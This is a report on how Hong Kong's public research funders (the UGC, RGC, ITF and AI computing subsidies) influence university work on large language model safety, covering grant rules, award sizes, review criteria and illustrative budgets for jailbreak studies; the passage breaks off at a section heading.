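# How public research grants shape work on large language model safety at Hong Kong universities

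## The funders, and what counts as LLM safety research

Artificial intelligence (AI) groups at Hong Kong's eight publicly funded universities pay for most of their projects with competitive grants. The Hong Kong government is the traditional source of these grants, and public bodies in mainland China are a growing one. Some of the groups' work now concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Part of that work is on safety, meaning how to stop LLMs and the software agents that run on them from causing harm. Funders have some influence over whether a group works on safety, and that influence depends partly on how much of the group's budget the grants cover.

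### How an AI group gets its money

The largest source of money is the block grant, which nobody in the group applies for. The University Grants Committee (UGC), which advises the government on higher education and distributes its funding, gives one to each of the eight universities, usually for three years at a time. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *The Funding Mechanism of the University Grants Committee* (2021), about 75% of the total is for teaching, about 23% is for research and the small remainder is for professional activities. The Hong Kong Government later reported that the teaching share had reached around 78% by 2022–25. Each university decides how to spend the money within the UGC's rules. The research element pays for staff, space and equipment, and to some extent for research itself.

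For an AI group, this means professors' salaries and funding for many of the doctoral students. The Hong Kong Government's *Head 190 — University Grants Committee*, part of the 2026–27 budget papers, lists 7,200 approved places for research students in 2024/25 and 10,664 students enrolled. Universities may exceed their approved numbers only on a cost-neutral basis, so they need other money for the remaining third, and supervisors' project grants are a likely source. The block grant can also pay for projects. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) uses it for direct grants, postdoctoral fellowships and research assistant professorships, according to CUHK's *Project Administration*. A professor can therefore start work on a new subject, including safety, with one student and no outside award.

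The University of Hong Kong (HKU) put its research funding for 2024–25 at HK$5.9 billion in its annual report (HKU, 2025). Of this, 61.3% came from the block grant, 24.7% from government departments, companies and other outside sources, 9.4% from research grants under the UGC and 4.6% from endowments. The block grant share comes to HK$3.6 billion, which looks high because the research element of the grant for all eight universities together can hardly exceed HK$5.5 billion a year. HKU is probably counting staff time that the UGC's formula treats as teaching.

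Leaving the block grant out gives a better picture of what a group competes for. CUHK's *Facts and Figures* breaks down the university's outside research money for 2023–24:

| Source | Share of CUHK's outside research money |
|---|---|
| Research grants under the UGC | 34.2% |
| Government departments and agencies | 20.0% |
| Charities, trusts and individual donors | 15.8% |
| Industry and others | 14.7% |
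| Innovation and Technology Fund | 13.7% |
| Quality Education Fund | 1.6% |

These figures cover every faculty from medicine to music, and an AI laboratory's own mix may look quite different.

Companies fund research through donations or through contracts in which they set the task. Contract research made up 7.2% of the value of ongoing projects at City University of Hong Kong in 2022/23, according to CityU's *Facts & Figures*. Since May 2025 a HK$1.5 billion government scheme has matched research funds that universities raise outside the public sector, so research on a subject chosen by a company can also receive public money.

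The Hong Kong Government announced that it had approved HK$68.1 billion for the 2025–28 block grant, an average cut of 4% from the HK$70.9 billion its usual method called for. Yiu's *Hong Kong public universities agree to return more funding if asked* reported that the universities had also accepted new terms, under which they agreed to align higher education with national development and the government may reduce their funding if they fail to meet their commitments. Neither change is specific to AI safety, but a smaller block grant leaves less room for work that no outside funder supports.

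Student numbers affect research indirectly, because they largely determine the teaching element. Yiu found that budget documents showed a 40% rise in funded places on computer science and information technology degrees, the largest rise in any subject. More students justify more teaching posts in computing, and the people who hold them will also do research on topics they choose.

Four public sources pay for projects on top of all this:

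- The Research Grants Council (RGC), which works under the UGC, awards peer-reviewed grants for academic research.
- The Innovation and Technology Fund (ITF) is the Hong Kong government's fund for applied research and for moving technology out of universities.
- The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the mainland's main funder of basic research, has admitted some Hong Kong applicants since 2019, and national ministries run programmes of their own.
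- The governments of Shenzhen, the mainland city across the border, and of Guangdong, the province around it, also award grants. Some of these go to research institutes that Hong Kong universities have set up in Shenzhen.

Hong Kong's AI policy emphasises using AI. The Legislative Council's *Background brief on the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) describes a strategy of building infrastructure and promoting an "application-oriented approach". The main items include a HK$3 billion subsidy for computing time and a new Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute to bring AI into local industries. Its coverage of safety is mostly about governance. The government has issued guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI, and it expects the institute to promote standards. These measures concern responsible use, and a university group could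 not apply under them for money to study why a model misbehaves.

### Where LLM safety begins and ends

In this report, LLM safety means research on preventing language models and the agents built on them from causing harm. It includes work on misuse, deception by models, alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for building a weapon.

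This broad definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. Its glossary defines a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security more narrowly, as resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code.

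Other researchers distinguish safety from security by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, reserve "safety" for harm that nobody intended and "security" for deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with message transmission. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but guarding against an eavesdropper who alters the message and recomputes the number takes a secret key. On this view, tricking a model past its filters to obtain malicious code is a security problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, likewise puts misuse under security, and harmful content, bias and invented facts under safety.

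Lin and colleagues argue that a sharp line would help funding agencies direct money at particular risks. They may be right about designing a grant programme, but the line works badly for counting grants. A jailbreak requires a hostile user and succeeds when the model's training to refuse fails, so a jailbreak project concerns both an attack and the model's behaviour. Sorting by intent would exclude most jailbreak research from the count because of the vocabulary its investigators use.

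Four neighbouring fields are easy to confuse with LLM safety.

**Trustworthy AI** is the broadest label, and many Hong Kong grants use it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives several definitions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. TrustLLM, a study of language models, uses eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Because safety is only one of these eight, a "trustworthy AI" grant could fund work on fairness alone.

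**Cybersecurity** protects computers, networks and data. It overlaps with LLM safety when an attacker targets the model's behaviour. A project that uses a language model to find faults in banking software counts only as cybersecurity.

**Content moderation** counts as LLM safety research when it filters a chatbot's own answers, but not when it deals only with what people post. For example, Ming Ming Chiu of the Education University of Hong Kong won an RGC fellowship to detect false claims about COVID-19 on social media in four languages, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Such claims do serious harm, but people can spread them without a language model.

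**AI ethics** is the study of which uses of AI are right and who should answer for them. Its researchers often work in law or philosophy. The same article describes a fellowship for Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at HKU, to study whether technology is making law redundant.

Three invented grant titles show how the definition works. "Defending Large Language Model Agents against Jailbreaks" clearly fits. "Detecting Hate Speech on Cantonese Forums with Large Language Models" clearly does not, even though it mentions both a language model and a harm, because people write the posts and the model only sorts them. "Robust and Trustworthy Foundation Models" is doubtful. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, and language models are the best-known kind, but the grant holder might work on jailbreaks, on cameras that fail in fog, or on the privacy of hospital records. The word "robust" is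 ambiguous, since some researchers use it to mean resistance to malicious users and others use it to mean steady accuracy when the data change.

Grants therefore fall into three classes:

- **Class A** names LLM safety, jailbreaks, misuse of language models, or alignment with human intentions.
- **Class B** names trustworthy or secure AI in general, including robustness, privacy, fairness and attacks on models of other kinds.
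- **Class C** is all other AI, including work to make language models more capable and work that applies them to some task.

The jailbreak title belongs in A, the foundation-model title in B and the hate-speech title in C. In computer vision and translation research, "alignment" often means matching pictures to captions, or words in one language to words in another. A grant for that kind of alignment goes in C.

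Classifying grants by title will misplace some of them. A group can write jailbreak papers on a class B grant, and some do so on a class C grant, so the number of class A awards is a low estimate of how many grants pay for safety work. Some class A grants may also not pay for safety work, if an applicant puts a fashionable word in the title and then studies something else.

### How a funder can steer

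Grant schemes differ most plainly in who picks the subject. In an open call, researchers propose their own topics and the funder chooses among the proposals. In a directed call, the funder names the topics first. The RGC's General Research Fund and its Early Career Scheme, for new academics, are open calls, which the Hong Kong Government describes as competitions on academic quality and merit. They matter a great deal to individual professors, but together they supplied only about 5% of HKU's research money in 2023/24, according to HKU's *Research Profiles*. The distinction between open and directed calls can blur, since a directed call whose only topic is "artificial intelligence" leaves an AI researcher almost as free as an open one.

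An open call still leaves a funder with ways to steer, and so do the rules on eligibility and spending.

| Channel | What the funder does | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Names the subjects of a directed call | Texts of calls, compared with awards before and after |
| Judges and criteria | Picks the reviewers and sets what they reward | Published criteria and panel lists; success rates by subject |
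| Industry partners | Makes a company's contribution a condition | Scheme rules; sponsors named in lists of awards |
| Who may apply | Admits only certain ranks, universities or legal entities | Eligibility rules; changes in who wins after a rule changes |
| Where the money is spent | Confines spending to one place or to certain costs | Grant conditions; addresses and funding statements on papers |
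| Prestige | Confers an award that promotion committees value | Promotion criteria; surveys of academics and interviews with them |

Judges are the hardest of these to study. The RGC relies on panels of local and overseas academics, chaired by overseas members, and on more than 12,000 outside reviewers. If its open calls produced very few class A awards, the reason could be that reviewers disliked the subject or that hardly anyone proposed it. Telling these apart would require the rejected applications, sorted by subject, as well as the list of winners.

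Funding statements in papers link a grant to a finished study, but a professor may credit a grant for work the group would have done anyway. Only comparisons of similar researchers with and without a grant, or the researchers' own accounts, can suggest what a group would otherwise have studied.

Chiu told The Standard that the fellowship brought "time, funding and prestige". The prestige also matters to his university, which had a financial reason to value the award too. Under the formula described in 2021, the UGC divided 26% of the research element, or about 6% of the whole block grant, according to each university's success in winning RGC grants. This gives a university a reason to value an RGC award above one of equal size from elsewhere. The other 74% followed the Research Assessment Exercise, a periodic grading of each university's research in which published work counts heavily. A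 good paper on jailbreaks can earn credit there regardless of who funded it.

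## Research Grants Council: open competition and named themes

The RGC puts more money into competitions where researchers choose the subject than into those where it names the subject. In June 2026 it awarded HK$1.18 billion through its two open calls for individual academics, the General Research Fund (GRF) and the Early Career Scheme (ECS), according to the University Grants Committee's *Research Grants Council announces funding results of General Research Fund*. A month later it awarded HK$320 million through the Theme-based Research Scheme (TRS), its main call on named themes. A professor seeking money to study jailbreaks will usually try the GRF first, or the ECS if new to academia.

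### From application to award

Eligibility depends on the applicant's job. According to CUHK's staff guide *General Research Fund (GRF)*, from about 2020, the principal investigator must hold a full-time post at one of the eight universities, at a grade between assistant lecturer and professor. The investigator must spend at least 80% of their time on degree-level work, and the university must pay their whole salary. Visiting staff may apply if their appointment covers at least a year and the length of the project. Staff whose salaries come from outside research grants may not. A postdoctoral researcher on a professor's grant can therefore do safety research but cannot lead a GRF project on it. Professors on secondment to a research institute in mainland China stay eligible, which matters for those who also run a laboratory in Shenzhen.

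The applicant picks one of five subject panels: biology and medicine, business studies, engineering, humanities and social sciences, or physical sciences. A proposal on LLMs would normally go to the engineering panel, under the discipline Computing Science and Information Technology. The RGC does not limit how many proposals a university may submit, and HKU submitted 869 for 2026/27.

Applicants may ask the RGC in writing to keep particular experts from reviewing their proposal. A November 2025 briefing at Hong Kong Shue Yan University described the review process for the RGC's parallel schemes for self-financing colleges, and the GRF probably follows much the same order. A subject convenor on the panel assigns each proposal to several members, known as readers. The first reader nominates the external reviewers, the readers weigh the reviews and suggest a rating, and the panel settles the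 final rating before the RGC approves the money. The first reader's choice could matter a good deal for LLM safety, which has no discipline code of its own, because a specialist in network security and a specialist in machine translation may judge the same jailbreak proposal quite differently.

Academic quality is the overriding criterion in CUHK's guide. It has four parts: the merit of the proposal, the investigator's qualifications and track record, originality, and whether the team can finish in time. Four lesser criteria carry equal weight with one another:

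- the university's commitment to the project;
- its contribution to academic or professional development, where that applies;
- its potential for social, cultural or economic application;
- the availability of money from outside the RGC.

None of these criteria mentions a subject, but they may not affect all subjects equally. The track-record criterion favours professors who have already published on safety over those who want to move into it from, say, computer vision. The criterion on outside money exists because some fields attract more private funding than others. It could help a safety proposal that no company would pay for, or hurt one if the panel thinks industry already supports all language model research.

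The RGC also influences open calls informally. At a 2025 public forum, panel chairs gave applicants tips on writing competitive proposals and described the latest trends in their fields, according to the government news report *Research Grants Council Forum held* (2025). A professor who hears from a panel chair that a subject is gaining attention has a reason to propose it, even though the call leaves the choice open.

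Proposal ratings run up to 5. The RGC's threshold for "high-quality" research is 4.5, according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University secures funding for 49 research projects*. Of Lingnan's 49 successful projects in 2026/27, 35 reached that threshold. The other 14 won funding with lower scores, so a proposal can succeed without a near-perfect rating.

The results come out in late June of the year after the application. Jailbreak research becomes outdated quickly, and the models a proposal plans to attack may be obsolete by the time the money arrives. Applicants therefore have a reason to propose a general method or question and choose the models later.

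Demand has grown faster than the budget. The table combines the RGC results the Hong Kong Government published for 2024/25 with those the University Grants Committee published for the next two rounds. Each average is the total amount awarded divided by the number of awards.

| Round | GRF applications | GRF awards | Success rate | Total awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 3,533 | 1,046 | 30% | HK$980 million | HK$0.94 million |
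| 2025/26 | 3,844 | 1,164 | 30% | HK$1,043 million | HK$0.90 million |
| 2026/27 | 4,215 | 1,277 | 30% | HK$1,040 million | HK$0.81 million |

The RGC has kept the success rate steady by cutting the average award by about 13% in two years. The Early Career Scheme (ECS) funds a slightly larger share of proposals but gives smaller awards. In 2026/27 it funded 206 of 617 proposals (33%), with an average award of HK$0.68 million.

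Asia Research News put the 2026/27 GRF success rate for Computing Science and Information Technology at 31.7% across the eight universities, slightly above the overall rate. An LLM researcher therefore has roughly the same chance of funding as applicants in other subjects. The RGC's disciplines are too broad to provide separate figures for safety proposals.

A GRF project normally lasts up to three years, or four to five if its aims cannot be reached sooner. According to CUHK's guide, an engineering budget needs strong justification to exceed HK$1.2 million, and the minimum is HK$150,000. Awards tend to be well under HK$1.2 million. HKU won HK$256.2 million for 287 projects in 2026/27, an average of HK$0.89 million. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University won the most money in engineering, and its 240 projects across all subjects averaged HK$0.82 million (PolyU, 2026).

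The engineering panel seems to award standard amounts. CUHK's *RGC General Research Fund and Early Career Scheme 2026/27* lists the awards to its engineering faculty. Twelve projects received exactly HK$894,156, and four more received HK$670,617, exactly three-quarters of that. The twelve include projects on recommender systems, 3D design and computer memory, which are very unlikely to cost the same. If the panel does set sums this way, a safety project that needs little equipment gets about as much as another project that needs more.

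Professors can hold several awards at once. Lingnan's president told Asia Research News that nine of its academics had won RGC funding two years in a row, and another four years in a row. Since most projects last up to three years, many of these awards must overlap. A group with two overlapping grants can use one for an established subject and the other for a newer one such as LLM safety, which is less risky than moving into the subject with a single grant.

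### What one GRF award buys

HKU's average award of about HK$893,000 is a good basis for a worked example. The Hong Kong PhD Fellowship, through which the RGC supports doctoral students, can be used to estimate the cost of a researcher. It pays HK$28,400 a month for 2026/27, according to *Hong Kong PhD Fellowship Scheme (2026/2027)*, a notice from the Indonesian university ITB. This is only a benchmark, because a research assistant's salary may differ and an employer has other costs.

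At that rate, the whole award would pay one person for 31 months. Three years would cost HK$1,022,400, about HK$130,000 more than the award. The average ECS award would pay for just under 24 months. Spending either award entirely on one assistant would leave none of it for computing or conferences.

If the professor instead hires one assistant for two years, that costs HK$681,600 and leaves about HK$211,000 for everything else. GRF money can pay for high-performance computing, software licences and datasets as well as staff, equipment and travel, so the professor could spend much of the remainder on experiments.

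A typical jailbreak study might put 500 harmful requests to five models, using ten methods of attack and 20 attempts each:

500 × 5 × 10 × 20 = 500,000 answers

If each exchange runs to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for their models), the test uses 500 million tokens. A second model that reads every answer to judge whether the attack worked would use about as many again. At an assumed price of HK$40 per million tokens, the study would cost HK$40,000. At five times that price, it would cost HK$200,000, nearly all the remainder. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer could raise the cost further.

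A group that wants to retrain a model needs to rent processors. At an illustrative price of HK$20 an hour for one advanced AI chip, HK$100,000 buys 5,000 hours, or eight chips running for 26 days. This is enough for many rounds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples), but far too little to train a leading model from scratch. Market rates vary widely, but staff time would remain the largest cost at most plausible prices.

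The GRF therefore suits research that tests or adjusts existing models, which includes much LLM safety work, but it is a poor fit for research on building larger models. This makes safety a practical choice for a small group, whether or not the RGC intended it.

CUHK's *Guidelines on Accounting Arrangements for RGC Grants* (2023) tells staff to allow four months on average for budget revisions that need the RGC's own approval. A group that discovers mid-project that it needs access to an expensive new model could therefore lose several months of work on it.

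The RGC raised the number of PhD Fellowship places to 400 for 2025/26. Each fellowship covers a doctoral student's stipend for three years and provides HK$14,200 a year for conferences and research travel. The student's supervisor could therefore keep the GRF award for computing and a second researcher.

### Larger grants on topics researchers choose

The RGC offers bigger sums to teams through the Collaborative Research Fund (CRF), which supports projects across disciplines and universities. One of its three branches, the Collaborative Research Project Grant, pays for staff, equipment and general expenses, and a team with remarkable results can apply for renewal. Another, the Collaborative Research Equipment Grant, pays for major equipment that one university could not afford alone, which might include a shared computing cluster, or for fees to use such equipment elsewhere. The universities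 match the money from the equipment grant.

The third branch, the Young Collaborative Research Grant (YCRG), gives early-career academics their first experience of leading a team. The Research Grants Council's *Collaborative Research Fund Overview and Guidance Notes (YCRG)* (2023) set the award at HK$2 million to HK$5 million, normally for up to three years. The lead applicant and at least half of the co-investigators must have spent no more than three years as an associate professor and no more than 12 years in research since their doctorate.

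Each university may submit only five YCRG proposals a year, so applicants first compete within their own university. An academic may lead only one CRF application of any type in each cycle and can win the YCRG as leader only once. In the 2023 round, teams applied in April, and the RGC interviewed a shortlist in December and announced the results around the new year.

Applicants choose the subject. The RGC considers academic merit, whether the work could grow into an area of research strength, whether the team's members gain from working together, and whether the team can manage the project. These criteria fit LLM safety reasonably well, because a computer scientist who finds a jailbreak may need a psychologist or a lawyer to judge the harm it could do. The five-proposal limit may be a bigger obstacle than the RGC's reviewers, since a university has to rank a safety team against young researchers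 in fields such as chemistry and history.

The RGC Research Fellow Scheme and Senior Research Fellow Scheme each normally offer ten places per round across all disciplines, and the fellowships run for 60 months, according to *Research Fellow Scheme (RFS) and RGC Senior Research Fellow Scheme (SRFS)*, a page on the French funding database Fundit. A Research Fellow's university receives about HK$5.6 million, roughly the value of six average GRF awards. The money can pay for a replacement teacher to free the professor's time, as well as for research staff and equipment. With so few places, the schemes can shape a few careers in AI but hardly the field as a whole.

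The RGC also runs joint schemes with the NSFC, which belong with the mainland programmes open to Hong Kong scholars.

### The topics the RGC names

The TRS aims to focus academic research on themes of strategic importance to Hong Kong's long-term development. HKUST's symposium programme, *Theme-Based Research Scheme Public Symposium 2024* (2024), gives the maximum award as HK$75 million in direct costs over five years. Between the scheme's start in 2011 and 2024, the RGC awarded HK$3.36 billion to 84 projects, an average of HK$40 million each. That average is worth about 45 GRF awards of the kind HKU receives.

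The Research Grants Council's *Research Themes and Grand Challenge Topics*, issued for the 2024 call, has four themes and 20 topics.

| Theme | Grand challenge topics |
|---|---|
| Understanding diseases and disease prevention | Infectious diseases; understanding disease mechanisms to improve health; stem cells and regenerative medicine; disease prevention and management |
| Developing a sustainable environment | Water pollution and treatment; sustainable built environment; energy efficiency, conservation, conversion and harvesting; air quality; food production and food security |
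| Enhancing Hong Kong's position as a business centre | International financial centre; business through networking; business services; innovation and business creation; financial and regulatory technologies |
| Advancing emerging research and innovations | Big data and artificial intelligence; imaging, robotics and smart manufacturing; urban infrastructure and smart city; education and digital citizenship; quantum technology; integrated circuits |

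For 2027/28 the RGC has added a topic on "Low Altitude, Aerospace, and Space Technologies", according to the University Grants Committee's *Research Grants Council announces funding results of Areas of Excellence Scheme* (2026). "Low altitude" refers to drones and other aircraft that fly close to the ground.

The RGC has a separate topic for AI but defines it by application. Proposals should be "motivated by applications relevant to Hong Kong", and the examples include health care, education, electronic finance and policy-making. Another example, "enhancing safety of the society", is about using data and AI to make the city safer, for instance by predicting floods, not about whether the AI itself is safe. The list of examples is open-ended, so a team could still fit safety work in. Protecting a hospital's chatbot against jailbreaks would count as a health care application. A study of why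 language models deceive their users, with no particular application in mind, would be much harder to fit under the topic.

The RGC also wrote that, for this topic, substantial support from major players, particularly commercial companies, would be "a distinct advantage". Banks and hospitals that run chatbots may well want to pay for protection against misuse, but they have less reason to support research on the risks of models not yet on the market.

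The Strategic Topics Grant (STG) is a newer directed call for teams, and its topics change from year to year. The RGC pays 90% of each award and the universities pay the rest. The 2024/25 topics included AI in health care. In 2025/26 HKUST won two of the five grants, one on carbon storage in mangroves and seagrass and the other on AI chips for robots, each worth about HK$27 million including university funding. For 2026/27 the RGC chose three themes about ageing, which according to HKUST are the health and care of older people, technology for an older population, and the economic and financial side of ageing.

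AI researchers have had success under these themes by applying their methods to older people's health. One HKUST project will use a language model to coach Parkinson's patients through exercises. Bad advice from the model could harm patients, so the team may need to do some safety testing, although the call does not require it.

The Areas of Excellence (AoE) Scheme differs from both. PolyU says its purpose is to help universities build on their existing strengths, which leaves the universities to decide what those strengths are. In 2026/27 the RGC gave HK$158 million to four AoE projects, on medical imaging, smart manufacturing, neutron scattering and the wildlife trade. A university would need an established safety group to make a strong case for AoE funding in that field.

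AI safety, alignment and trustworthy AI do not appear in the 2024 TRS list, the 2026/27 STG themes or the topic added for 2027/28. The closest recent award, an accounting professor's TRS project at PolyU on managing AI risk for businesses, mainly concerns how companies use AI. The omission puts safety researchers at a disadvantage, since the RGC makes its largest awards through directed calls. But the STG themes change between rounds, so the RGC could add AI safety in a later round without redesigning the scheme.

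### National strategy and academic merit

When the RGC announced the AoE and TRS results in July 2026, its chairman, Timothy Tong, said the successful proposals "fully demonstrate the RGC's proactive approach to aligning with national development strategies", and he singled out AI, smart manufacturing and advanced materials. In the same announcement, the RGC attributed the AoE awards to peer review "based on academic and scientific merits". It had described its assessment of GRF and ECS proposals in similar terms a month earlier.

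The TRS can be both strategic and merit-based because the RGC chooses the topics with policy in mind and reviewers then judge the proposals. The RGC introduced the low-altitude topic explicitly to keep research in line with national priorities and government policies. A panel can then pick the best aerospace proposal purely on its science, although the decision to invite aerospace proposals was political.

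This explanation works less well for the AoE, which has no comparable set of themes. Smart manufacturing fits Tong's list, but the wildlife trade does not obviously fit it. Some of the alignment may have been identified only after the projects were selected. Tong noted that over a third of the selected AoE and TRS proposals involved applications of AI, and researchers in medicine and chemistry now use AI with or without government encouragement.

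National strategy, as Tong described it, favours AI that industry can use. Tong praised researchers for turning their work into "practical industry solutions" and did not mention the risks of AI. A safety team competing for a TRS grant has good reason to present its work as an application, but it can present the same work as basic research in the GRF.

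## Innovation and Technology Fund and other government money for applied AI

The Innovation and Technology Fund (ITF) pays for research that companies or public bodies can put to use. Applicants therefore have to show that their research is good and who will use the results. According to the *Guide to Filling in the Application Forms* (2023), the Innovation and Technology Commission, the government department that runs the fund, gives no priority to "upstream or theoretical research" because the RGC already supports it. A team that has reached the applied stage on a large RGC grant may apply to the ITF to fund the next step.

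By the end of 2025 the ITF had put about HK$1 billion into more than 350 AI-related research projects, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ2*, a reply to a legislator in January 2026. This is roughly HK$2.9 million a project, three and a half times the average GRF award in 2026/27. The reply also reports over HK$1.4 billion for AI-related projects that strengthen manufacturing. Much of this money has probably gone to factories, not universities, since the government cited it as an example of help for traditional industries such as textiles, and one ITF scheme subsidises smart production lines.

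### The Innovation and Technology Support Programme

University groups deal with the ITF mostly through the Innovation and Technology Support Programme (ITSP). The Commission handled 738 ITSP applications in 2025, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Head 155 — Government Secretariat*, part of the 2026–27 budget papers. The programme has three kinds of project, and the terms below come from StartmeupHK's *Innovation and Technology Support Programme (ITSP)*, a page on a government site for start-ups.

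| | Platform | Seed | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Applied research with commercial potential | Exploratory work that could lead to applied research | Applied research with a company as co-applicant |
| Longest duration | 24 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Companies' share of the cost | At least 10% | None required | At least 50% |
| Most a university can receive | No fixed ceiling | HK$1.4 million | Matches the company's money |
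| Owner of the results | University | University | The company, if it pays at least half |

A platform budget above HK$50 million needs approval from the legislature's Finance Committee, according to CUHK's *Innovation and Technology Support Programme (Platform & Seed) 2024/25*.

The sponsor of a platform project should normally be a future user of the results, and it may not sell equipment or services to the project. It can contribute cash, equipment or consumables, but its employees' time does not count towards the 10%. It should pay at least half before the work starts and the rest before the midpoint. Most applicants need a sponsor with no ties to them, but at universities a company owned by the project's leader can act as sponsor if the university agrees. The Commission may waive sponsorship for a project initiated by a government department or statutory body if the project clearly serves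 the community and has trouble finding a sponsor.

The minimum company contribution to a HK$3 million platform project is HK$300,000. According to the Hong Kong Government, companies that take part in ITF projects can claim back 40% of what they invest, which brings the net cost down to HK$180,000, or only 6% of the total. A company that paid half of a collaborative project of the same size would spend HK$1.5 million and get HK$600,000 back. The Commission favours platform projects with more sponsors or larger contributions, so an applicant who finds only the minimum is at some disadvantage.

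Ownership of results matters more here than in the RGC's open calls, whose criteria do not mention it. The university owns what a platform project produces but must normally license it to anyone interested, because the Commission intends these projects to benefit a whole industry. The Commission expects the university to charge for the results where appropriate. A sponsor that wants exclusive rights needs the Commission's approval in advance, or it can instead pay for a collaborative project and own the results.

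The Commission pays the money yearly, and only if the project has met its agreed milestones and the sponsor has paid. It does not normally pay the salaries of existing teaching staff, and it excludes general IT equipment. Up to half of the research can take place in mainland China, which helps groups with a second laboratory in Shenzhen.

A panel of academics, business people and officials advises on applications, after the fund's secretariat has screened them and, where necessary, consulted outside reviewers. The Commission publishes the weight of each criterion:

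| Criterion | Platform | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and technology | 20% | 36% |
| Technical capability | 20% | 32% |
| Financial considerations, including sponsorship | 16% | 8% |
| Plan for use or sale of the results | 16% | 4% |
| Fit with government policy or the community's interest | 12% | 8% |
| Intellectual property and sharing of benefits | 8% | 4% |
| Management | 8% | 8% |

Seed projects come closest to the RGC's approach, since the first two criteria carry 68% of the marks. Applicants still have to describe a possible use, but a weak answer loses them few marks. A seed grant at its ceiling also gives a professor more money, about HK$930,000 a year compared with about HK$270,000 from an average GRF award spread over three years.

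Researchers choose their own topics, but the Commission encourages some. When it announced the 2026 round, which ran from May to July, it welcomed proposals in areas that the mainland's 15th Five-Year Plan emphasises, such as quantum technology and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot), according to its *Application period of 2026 Innovation and Technology Support Programme* (2026). It also said it would accept eligible proposals in other areas.

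### Start-ups, laboratories and research centres

Since October 2023, the Research, Academic and Industry Sectors One-plus Scheme (RAISe+) has matched other funding for university teams that could become start-ups, to bring their research closer to the market. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development and the "AI for All"* (2026), a paper that government officials submitted in June, reported 73 projects after three rounds, 22 of which involved AI, with uses such as health care, supply chains and visual sensors. A professor with a working filter for chatbots could apply, but one who has only found a new way to break chatbots would first need to turn it into a product, such as a testing service.

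InnoHK, the government's research cluster, supports whole laboratories. By June 2026 it had 16 for AI and robotics, with about 1,200 people. The government told legislators in its budget that these laboratories concentrate on technologies such as AI-driven robotics for health care, logistics, manufacturing and construction. At least one, the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center, has a direct reason to work on LLM safety because it builds a local language model. Funding a laboratory should also give its director more freedom to put a few people on an unplanned problem than a two-year project would.

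The ITF's research and development centres cover five fields. The centre most relevant to LLMs is the Hong Kong Applied Science and Technology Research Institute (ASTRI), which handles information and communications technologies. It started 35 projects in that field in 2025 and had 139 under way. The centres work mainly on what industry asks for, but a university can carry out most of the research on a centre's project and negotiate over who owns the results. A centre may receive HK$2.8 million for a seed project, twice as much as a university.

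A security researcher who applies through a centre may have to persuade its experts as well as the people who run the fund. At LSCM, the logistics research centre, staff choose six to ten members of an expert panel to assess each batch of platform proposals against the Commission's framework.

One newer ITF scheme, the Frontier Technology Research Support Scheme, does support basic research. It offers HK$100 million to HK$300 million for each successful application, and only the eight publicly funded universities can lead one. AI is among its seven fields. According to the Commission's *Funding Guidelines for Frontier Technology Research Support Scheme* (2025), a project must bring a leading researcher from overseas, who should have worked outside Hong Kong and the mainland for at least three of the past ten years. The researcher's previous job should generally not have been full-time in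 either place, which rules out most professors already in the city. Priority may go to leaders whose overseas colleagues will make up at least half of the team.

Under the scheme, the government pays up to half of staff costs and up to four-fifths of equipment and other direct costs. If a project spent HK$100 million on each category, the government would contribute up to HK$130 million, and the university and its backers would cover at least HK$70 million. A university could use the scheme to recruit a well-known alignment researcher and start a group, and it would not need a product. It would have to choose that person over candidates in fields such as quantum computing and brain science, and find the matching money.

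### Computing time from the Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme

The government also subsidises computing through the Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme (AISS), which is separate from the ITF. The scheme opened in October 2024 with HK$3 billion for three years, mainly to help universities, research institutions and companies use the supercomputing centre at Cyberport, a government-backed technology park. The centre provides 60% of Hong Kong's computing power. Part of the HK$3 billion pays for the centre's cybersecurity and for promotional work. Government departments have also led approved projects. According to Futu, a financial news service, a committee that the government appointed in August 2024 assesses applications for computing power and advises on how to run the scheme.

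By June 2026 the scheme had committed nearly HK$1.4 billion to over 30 projects, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's paper. This was a little under half its budget, 20 months into its 36-month term. The commitments average about HK$45 million a project, more than 50 times the average GRF award, but the support comes as computing time and cannot be used to pay students.

At the illustrative price of HK$20 an hour for an advanced chip, HK$45 million would buy 2.25 million hours, or 256 chips running for a year. Training a large model takes that much. The jailbreak study costed in the previous section needs only HK$40,000 to HK$200,000 of computing, so a scheme on this scale does little for it. Some safety research uses more, such as training several versions of a model on different data to see which becomes harder to misuse, but awards of this size suit building models better than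 testing them.

The projects shown publicly follow the same pattern. *資助人工智能研發 成果轉化惠民* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Hong Kong's Information Services Department, describes a September 2026 event where officials presented a medical model that speeds up the writing of surgical reports and a trial of generative AI in banking. The banking trial covers "risk management", but this means banks using AI to detect fraud and bad loans, so it would count as an application of AI under this report's definition of LLM safety.

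The 2026 Policy Address, the chief executive's annual statement of plans, added HK$1 billion to the scheme. The Information Services Department reported that the money would support the new Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute (AIRDI) with advanced computing for frontier research. It also reported that the government would make the scheme more flexible. Smaller awards with simple terms would help safety groups most.

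### The new AI institute

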